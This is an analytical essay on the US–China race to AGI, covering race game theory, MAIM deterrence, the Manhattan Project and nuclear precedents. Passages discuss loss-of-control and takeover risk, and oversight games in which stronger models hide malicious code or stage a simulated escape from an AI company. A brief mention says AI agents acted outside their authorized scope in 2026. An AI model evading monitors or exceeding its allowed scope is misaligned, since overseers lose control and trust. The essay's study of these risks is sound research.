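Max Tegmark answered Amodei's plan for a dominant coalition of democracies two days later in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (Tegmark, 2024), an essay that also circulates as *The Hopium Wars*. He calls a race to AGI a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which at least leaves the winner ahead. He argues that both sides would face disaster as soon as either one finished, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His argument applies whenever AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before anyone can control it.

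Tegmark thinks most work on making language models safe trains them not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He compares this training to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He answers readers who doubt that machines can have goals by pointing out that someone fleeing a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it is conscious. Engineers chose the missile's target, but nobody knows exactly what aims training has given an AI model.

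Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company says it has a secret plan, he won't believe it, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI under control and so should share the plan. This is a good argument against secret plans, but commenters on the essay named several published ones, and one commenter described his own. Tegmark replied that the commenter's plan had no proofs or numerical limits on the risk, which regulators demand for airplanes and reactors. The commenter thought several imperfect safeguards together might be enough.

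That November, Tegmark also criticized the commission's call for an AGI project. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. This goes too far, since the recommendation does not address the control problem or claim to have solved it. He also overstates the agreement among experts. He cites a 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leading researchers in warning that AI could cause human extinction. Someone can sign that statement and still think that careful developers would probably keep control, as the three company heads evidently do. He argues more convincingly that a close race leaves no time to solve the remaining problems and tempts each side to hand decisions to the AI.

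Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers don't design an AI's aims but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and that many different aims could produce that behavior. They compare this to natural selection, which favored people who had many descendants, yet people ended up wanting sex and sweet food, then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They also think developers will get only one real try, because tests on a weak AI may not show how it will behave once it is strong enough to overpower people, and by then nobody can correct a mistake. If they are right, it makes no difference which country builds such an AI.

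This argument is a good reason to worry, but a weaker one for being nearly certain of disaster. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, test it and retrain it, while evolution has no such checks. Still, it is hard to use the nuclear precedent to answer the point about having only one try, because engineers learned to handle reactors and bombs safely partly from accidents that left most of humanity alive.

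### Why a state might race anyway

A state may have reason to race to AGI even if AGI is very dangerous. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy, so it is rational for each side to "ignore the risk".

A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose a controlled American AGI is worth 1 to the United States, a controlled Chinese AGI 0.5, and a loss of control 0. Suppose also that whoever races has a 60 percent chance of losing control, and that the United States would certainly finish first if it raced. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to the United States. Holding back while China races is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so racing is better even though it will probably end in a loss of control.

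But suppose a world in which neither country builds AGI is worth 0.8, and let *p* be the chance that China would also hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.4 if *p* is more than one-third. So with these numbers, the Lowy Institute's conclusion holds only if the chance that China would race anyway is more than two-thirds. If the risk of losing control were 10 percent instead of 60, racing would be better even if China were certain to hold back.

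One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei worries more about permanent dictatorship than about losing control, which would explain why he and Tegmark disagree. Tegmark answered that even someone who fears dictatorship more shouldn't build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He wants each country to ban AGI out of self-interest and develop "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Developers would have to prove to a regulator that a system was controllable before releasing it.

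Commenters found two problems with this. One is that a government could ban uncontrollable AI in consumer products while secretly building it for the military. The other is that defining tool AI as controllable doesn't tell anyone which systems qualify. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins clearly does, but it is much harder to tell whether a general assistant does, and a general assistant is what most customers want.

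### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The bomb's makers did once have to ask whether their own success could kill everyone. In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, met with theorists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton in person. Compton had been warning of a German bomb only weeks earlier, but he later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

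Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found that Teller had made unrealistic assumptions. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast a very hot region of air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than seemed likely, but the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

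The margin was thinnest at about 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the physicists had little experimental data.

The report contains a ratio of energy losses to gains, but people often describe this calculation as a probability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) mentions a story, which it calls apocryphal, that the chance of igniting the atmosphere came out below 3 in 100,000. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, gave the limit as three in a million. If the physics was right, ignition was impossible, and the remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake.

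Physicists from the same laboratories made such a mistake in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute little to the explosion. The Castle Bravo test was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and its fallout made people on nearby islands ill and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. An error that large in the 1942 calculation could have done much more harm.

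### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines the Compton constant as the probability that a race to AGI ends in a loss of control over the Earth. Tegmark, a co-author, has put it above 90 percent, and he wants AI companies to calculate their own figures instead of saying that they feel confident.

Engels and colleagues tried to measure one part of the problem, whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to get away with something and another tried to stop it. In one game, a model hid a malicious function in a computer program and the other looked for it. They then estimated how well oversight would work if people used a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, used that model to check a still stronger one, and so on.

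When the AI being overseen was stronger than its overseer by a margin that, in chess, would let it win about ten games out of eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10 percent in the hidden-code game, and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company. These rates fell further with larger gaps.

By comparison, American regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. But the success rates are a poor basis for a Compton constant because they vary more than fivefold between games, and the escape game was role-play in which another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. A real developer could also combine several kinds of oversight, or the AI could find a way around all of them.

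The comparison with 1942 suggests why a better number is hard to get. Konopinski and his colleagues could make every assumption as pessimistic as possible and still find that a well-understood energy loss would keep the reaction from spreading. AI researchers know of no similar limit on what a superintelligence could want or do. They also have no records of superintelligences to study, while airplane regulators have decades of flight records. If a company had to report a Compton constant today, the number would therefore mostly reflect its staff's opinions.

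Compton's demand for assurance before going ahead is still useful. A government that can't say whether the risk is one in a million or one in two doesn't have that kind of assurance. An advocate can decide to race without it, but then shouldn't cite the bomb project as an example of scientists checking first.

### A model of two teams

The risk also depends on how much safety a team gives up to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this choice.

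Each team has a capability, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of controlling the AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of a controlled AI and a 40 percent chance of a disaster for everyone.

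Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.8, China has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the United States chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If China lets it win, China's expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win instead, China would need a score above 0.2, which requires a safety level below 0.3. Its expected value would then also be below 0.3, so China has no reason to overtake the United States.

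If the United States chose 0.7 instead, its score would fall to 0.1. China could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better for China than the 0.35 it would get from an American victory. So 0.6 is as safe as the United States can be without giving China a reason to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

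Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

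Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk in these examples. The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, which might support a national AGI project, but a government that justified its project by calling Chinese success a catastrophe could lose most of the benefit of merging. Suppose a merger of companies turned a race among five moderately hostile teams into one between two countries that each thought the other's victory as bad as extinction. The risk would fall only from 60 to 50 percent, from 72 to 67 percent, or not noticeably, depending on what the teams knew.

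The paper leaves out uncertain information, varying levels of enmity between teams, and gradual change during the race, as its authors acknowledge. A reader quoted in LessWrong's *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator. The same discussion raised the possibility that some safety work wouldn't slow a team down because it makes AI more useful. That is true of current products, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions.

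Tegmark, or Yudkowsky and Soares, would most doubt the model's assumption that a team can reach complete safety just by taking enough precautions. If nobody knows how to get above a safety level of 0.2, a larger lead doesn't help. The model also treats capabilities as fixed, but a Chinese company can improve its capabilities by distilling or stealing American AI models.

### Spending a lead on safety

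Someone who takes loss of control seriously can still want to be far ahead if a lead improves safety, and many safety advocates do want this. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tegmark's complaint that the field has split, with one camp wanting to race to superintelligence "safely". He says its members typically think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own side to build it. The post's author agrees with Tegmark and concluded that most of the money and influence in effective altruism was in that camp.

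Aschenbrenner proposes that the leader use part of its lead to pause for six months for safety. In *Situational Awareness*, he also suggests that the leader could "cash in" some of its advantage by using much of its compute for safety research. A secure government project could also keep a dangerous model off the market, while a company with a rival a few weeks behind might lose its customers if it waited.

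The model gives a rough idea of how large the lead has to be. If safety improves steadily with the time spent on it, the leader's chance of keeping control is its lead in months divided by the months needed for complete safety. The table assumes that enmity is 1 and that both sides know how large the lead is.

| American lead | Safety takes 6 months | Safety takes 12 months | Safety takes 24 months |
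|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 7 months | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models would just cover Aschenbrenner's pause, but it would fall well short if safety work took the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow twice as much safety, up to the maximum. But nobody knows how long safety work will take, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even 24 months would be far too short.

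A national lead also doesn't necessarily give any one company time to be careful. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so the most cautious one may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, however far behind China is. Tegmark told Euronews (2024) that American companies were in an arms race with each other and that only national safety standards could stop it. A merged project would solve this problem, which is a better argument for centralization than speed is. But a law that applied to every company would also let the United States use its national lead, as Amodei now proposes, without a merger.

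Theft could erase the lead without making anyone safer. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole an automated AI researcher and was willing to be less careful, it could get through an intelligence explosion faster than the United States. The leader would then have no time to pause, even if it had started two years ahead.

Some people would race even if they never planned to release the result. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that they might want to study a dangerous AI in a laboratory before a rival had one. Telling them that AGI is dangerous would then make them race harder, unless they also believed that it could escape. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorized scope. Safety advocates see this as evidence that developers can't contain even current systems, while people who want a large lead see it as a reason to get far enough ahead to have time to fix such failures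 while they are still survivable.

### Would a crash program slow down?

A leader that doesn't know how far ahead it is may not dare to use its lead to improve safety. In the two-team model with an enmity of 1, a United States that knows only its own capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If China's capability is 0.1, the United States could have chosen 0.7, so not knowing adds 30 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Secrecy can help when the lead is small, since a United States that knew China was at 0.5 would choose only 0.3. But the argument for using a lead to improve safety is about large leads, where secrecy increases the risk.

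The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Nobody used the lead to slow down after the Alsos Mission found that Germany had no bomb. Oppenheimer later said that the scientists never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered. President Truman also wanted the first test to take place before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam, and it took place the day before the conference opened. The United States was still fighting Japan, which gave it another reason to hurry. But an AGI project would also have officials who found new reasons to want its product soon.

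Apollo is a better precedent for using a lead to pause for safety. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA rebuilt the spacecraft and flew no crew for about 20 months, even though President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade. It still reached the Moon first. The Soviet program had also lost a cosmonaut in 1967 and stopped flying crews for a year and a half, which made the American pause less risky. So a government program with a famous deadline can stop to fix a safety problem. But NASA stopped after a fatal accident that investigators could study, while an AGI project might have to pause before any disaster, based on warnings that some of its staff thought exaggerated.

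Secrecy can also keep people from recognizing a danger. In 1944 the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing large amounts of enriched uranium in water. Water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed to start a chain reaction, but the Army hadn't told the workers enough about what they were making for them to know this. By Richard Feynman's account, Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff learned how the material behaved. The Army gave in, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Someone from another site had to notice the danger first, and the strict separation Groves enforced between sites made that less likely. A secret AGI project would also have fewer outsiders who could spot its mistakes.

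Its designers could try to make up for this in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks of a project under direct government control.

Security would also take time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with existing parts could bring Chinese sabotage or surveillance devices into its data centers, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years "we may not have". A project that waited for secure equipment could spend several times the length of a seven-month lead before starting any work on control. If it didn't wait, it could lose the lead to theft and not find out until China appeared to have caught up.

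## How would China respond to an American crash program?

Germany never had to decide how to respond to the Manhattan Project because it didn't know the project existed. It also had no bombers that could reach Tennessee. Japan hit the project once, by accident, in March 1945, when one of its balloons carrying incendiary bombs struck a power line. This briefly cut the electricity at Hanford and set off an emergency shutdown. Only the Allies deliberately attacked a rival's atomic program. They raided the heavy-water plant in Norway, and American planes later bombed a uranium works at Oranienburg, near Berlin. Groves had asked for the Oranienburg attack mainly to keep the plant out of Soviet hands.

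An American AGI project would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. The one Berg and Ho describe would use more electricity than New York City, and satellites can photograph a data center of that size during construction. China could attack it with hackers or missiles, or cut off its supply of chips by blockading Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to build AGI could overpower everyone else, they would have a strong reason to stop the American project.

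### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if two assumptions that advocates of racing rely on are both true, a race defeats its own purpose.

One assumption is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual increase or interfere in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or China could still threaten to destroy American cities. The other assumption is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

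If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), describes China's choice as one between permanent subordination and military action. The action might be limited to a cyberattack on data centers, a conventional strike on chip factories or even a small nuclear weapon, in the hope that the United States wouldn't respond with all-out nuclear war. China would have to act before the project succeeded.

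Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, but the project would probably be too big for that. Or China might hold off from attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the results, but that would give China more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one secure site would also give an attacker a single target.

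This leaves out the possibility that China would be afraid to attack. Suppose Chinese leaders thought an American success had a 20 percent chance of ending their country's independence, while an attack had a 30 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would also end it. They would do better to wait. Katzke and Futerman get a stronger result because they assume that superintelligence would certainly be decisive and that everyone knows it. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. This shows that informed people find such a war plausible, but players don't have to live with the consequences.

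The second danger in the paper is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely, because if an AI improved fast enough to leave every rival behind, its makers would have little time to test their controls.

The third is damage to liberal democracy. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's, so a small group of officials or executives would no longer have to obey Congress or the courts. People want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles requires public debate, which a secret crash program would rule out. Aschenbrenner similarly warns of dictators whose robot police never refuse an order,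 but he trusts American institutions to contain the same power. He proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, which would do little if those leaders could later ignore the Senate.

Much of the argument that an American crash program could lead to war also applies to private companies that say openly that they want to build superintelligence, because a company that had one would pose the same danger. One reader of the paper suggested that the United States and China were already racing in ways they could plausibly deny, and that this hadn't led to war. A declared national project would remove that deniability.

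To win in any useful sense, the United States would have to avoid an attack, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy. Even if it had an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition once it had met the previous ones, its chance of meeting all three would be only about 51 percent.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Some people accept all this and still think a race is inevitable, because they see the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

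Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma. Winning would be so dangerous that a country would rather hold back if it knew its rival was holding back too. It would race only because it feared that the rival was racing. Their paper uses these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
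| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so the two stable outcomes are that both countries hold back or both race.

Changing one number turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2:

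| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 12 |
| **US races** | US 12, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing whether or not China races. Proof that China was holding back would only make racing more attractive, because the United States would get 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. The only stable outcome is that both countries race and each gets 1, instead of the 10 each would get if both held back.

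In practice, neither country would be sure what the other was doing. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But this threshold depends heavily on how good or bad it would be to race alone.

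| Value of racing alone | Holding back is better if the chance that the rival holds back is |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 11% |
| 6 | above 20% |
| 9 | above 50% |
| 12 | never high enough |

The paper includes an example in which holding back requires much more than 11 percent trust in China. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that wanted only to avoid the worst outcome would therefore build superintelligence, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build it. Racing looks so much better in this example because it leaves out the risks of war and damage to democracy. So two people who agree about game theory can still disagree about whether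 to race, because one thinks winning would be almost as bad as losing and the other doesn't.

Another reader objected that a state's interests may differ from its citizens'. Citizens of both countries might prefer mutual restraint, while each state would still do best by racing while the other held back. A president or party leadership that expected to control the superintelligence might assign winning a payoff of 12, when most citizens would assign it 2. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger, but it would benefit those who held the power, and the Chinese Communist Party has no liberal democracy to lose. Leaders would still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover, so the objection is strongest if they think those outcomes are unlikely. A third reader thought that commercial pressure at home could have the same effect, since a company may profit from racing even if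 its country doesn't.

Other researchers have not settled which game describes the race. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the more pessimistic model as a real possibility. In a newsletter about the study, RAND says that a prisoner's dilemma could play out if each country fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, but that both might instead decide the risks outweigh the benefits of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a series of moves by the two countries and thinks shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe and see how the game changes.

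Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment even though both acknowledge that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Businesses normally delay a large investment when they are very uncertain about it. But a danger that both countries share gives neither a reason to let the other go first. The Lowy Institute makes a similar argument for ignoring the risk. Tan's argument explains a race only if each country expects the other to go ahead.

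### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. The paper objects that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes China would do nothing to stop it. If the project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of the United States. If the project lost control of its AI, China would be in as much danger as everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage it in either case. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project, and the paper relies more on this mutual threat than on trust to restrain the two countries.

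Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They claim that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage deters states from trying. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to damage. The chips are hard to replace, the data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, and most companies have weak security.

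*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "escalation ladder" of steps a rival could take in response. The rival might begin by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly attack the data center's computers. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the site, and finally it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The country under attack could back down at any stage. To keep a small attack from turning into a war, the paper recommends that governments tell each other in advance what they would respond to, put data centers far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

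Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want the United States to compete in using AI throughout the economy and the military, and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. That is how Wang could call for winning the AI war and, two months later, argue against trying to monopolize superintelligence.

Chinese officials might not see MAIM as mutual. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents MAIM to general readers, says MAIM is designed "to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. For MAIM to be stable, the United States would also have to leave its own best projects open to Chinese sabotage. An American president would find that much harder to defend than a plan to sabotage China's projects.

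### Objections to MAIM

To deter an AI project, a state has to know what the project is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that countries can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Satellite images can show where a data center is, but not whether the AI running inside is answering customers' questions or designing the next AI. A country that guessed wrong might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

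Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They think MAIM would reduce it, because the threat of sabotage would push countries to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, finds this reasoning circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a believable threat to get them. States could agree to inspections first, but then they would be relying on an agreement before they had deterrence.

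Critics also doubt that anyone can say what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with MAD, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks has suggested that the red line for AI could be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI answers that companies will approach this gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. The partial automation that Amodei described in 2026 is one such step. Even developers find it hard to predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would have less information than they do.

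Hendrycks and Khoja say that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a red line for AI could be easier to cross unknowingly than one for blacking out a city. A company that raises AI's share of its research from 50 to 60 percent may not realize that Beijing considers this a threat to its survival.

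China may also have little time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, which they consider plenty of time. But China would have to detect the project, agree on what it meant and choose a response, and at the tenfold speedup Aschenbrenner expects, each month this took would add about nine months to the leader's advantage.

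Sabotage might also fail. MIRI points out that developers who find that someone has tampered with a model can restore an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the exercises on AI races that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both countries without stopping either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more favorable to deterrence, also predicts that sabotage would slow progress rather than halt it permanently.

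In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain why a believable threat might still not deter anyone. A country loses its AI program whether it gives in or refuses and suffers an attack. If the two losses are equal, it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then, because a determined country would have to spend money protecting its project, and threats aimed at fully automated research could persuade it to use less dangerous methods. This defense is reasonable, but it makes MAIM a way to slow a race rather than prevent one.

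A country could make its threat more frightening by threatening more than its rival's AI project. MIRI distinguishes between denial, which makes a project likely to fail, and punishment, which does enough harm that even a successful project isn't worth it. If sabotage can't reliably stop China or the United States from building superintelligence, the other country has to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Better computer security could also make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. That conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, because some of the measures that keep Chinese spies from stealing a model would also keep Chinese hackers from disabling it.

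Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits a bid for total dominance, and that the threat is self-defense. They add that other states could consider such a bid an act of war. Both governments could use this argument, since each would call its own project defensive. If states accepted the argument, an American project that had harmed nobody could give China a legal excuse for an attack.

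A national project might also make the United States easier to threaten. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so the country isn't quite a single decision-maker. China can threaten the White House, but the White House doesn't control every research team, as it would if they were merged into one project.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to build a frontier model. Other states could then see a violation sooner and stop it with less force, but everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience, drawing on changes that made the Cold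 War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country has less reason to start a war to avoid coming second if it expects to survive that outcome.

### Preventive attack in the nuclear age

The nuclear record is useful here because states have often feared that a rival was about to become much more powerful. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet nuclear program while only the United States had the bomb. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the country were "ruthlessly realistic", it would stop any foreign power except a firm and trusted ally from making atomic weapons, if necessary by destroying its ability to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for MAIM, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

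President Truman never ordered such an attack. The few bombs the United States had might not have forced a surrender, and many Americans saw preventive war as aggression. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if someone gave him the order.

American officials didn't know how little time they had, either. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Anyone planning to strike at the last possible moment would have been too late. This supports Arnold's objection, although American intelligence in 1949 had no satellites and the Soviet program had no commercial suppliers to watch.

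China's nuclear program has twice been a possible target of attack. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about action against it, and Khrushchev wasn't interested. The next year a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would probably only delay the bomb. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 not to attack without provocation, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, during border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never did.

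Some states did attack, with mixed results.

| Target | Attack | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret program to make uranium for bombs |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor near completion | Syria didn't rebuild it |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges | Iran replaced them and expanded |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and was at war with the United States again in 2026 |

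Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is fair as far as motives go, but if China attacked an American AI project, it would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons, and neither did Germany in the 1940s. Even North Korea deterred an American strike in 1994, before it had tested a bomb. The Clinton administration considered attacking its reactor but expected a very destructive war in Korea, so it negotiated instead.

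The Soviet Union also once faced an American project that could make its missiles useless. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against ballistic missiles that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders accused him of trying to disarm them. They planned ways to overwhelm the defense and tried to limit it through negotiations, but they didn't attack the laboratories. They had time because the system was many years from working. Chinese leaders might not have that time if AGI improved as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

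In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions under which AGI might tempt a state into a preventive war. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work implies that the risk of attack rises as leaders become more convinced that AI will be powerful. American advocates who describe AGI as a decisive weapon want Washington to act, but Beijing can read their arguments too. A public crash program would be stronger evidence of AGI's power, because governments don't usually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they don't believe in.

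So far, the public record mostly shows Chinese companies copying American models and Beijing supporting its own chipmakers. Those responses are much less dangerous than bombing a data center, and China could take them further if it felt more threatened. It could also build more nuclear weapons, so that an American AI would have more of them to find. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, though AI probably had little to do with that buildup.

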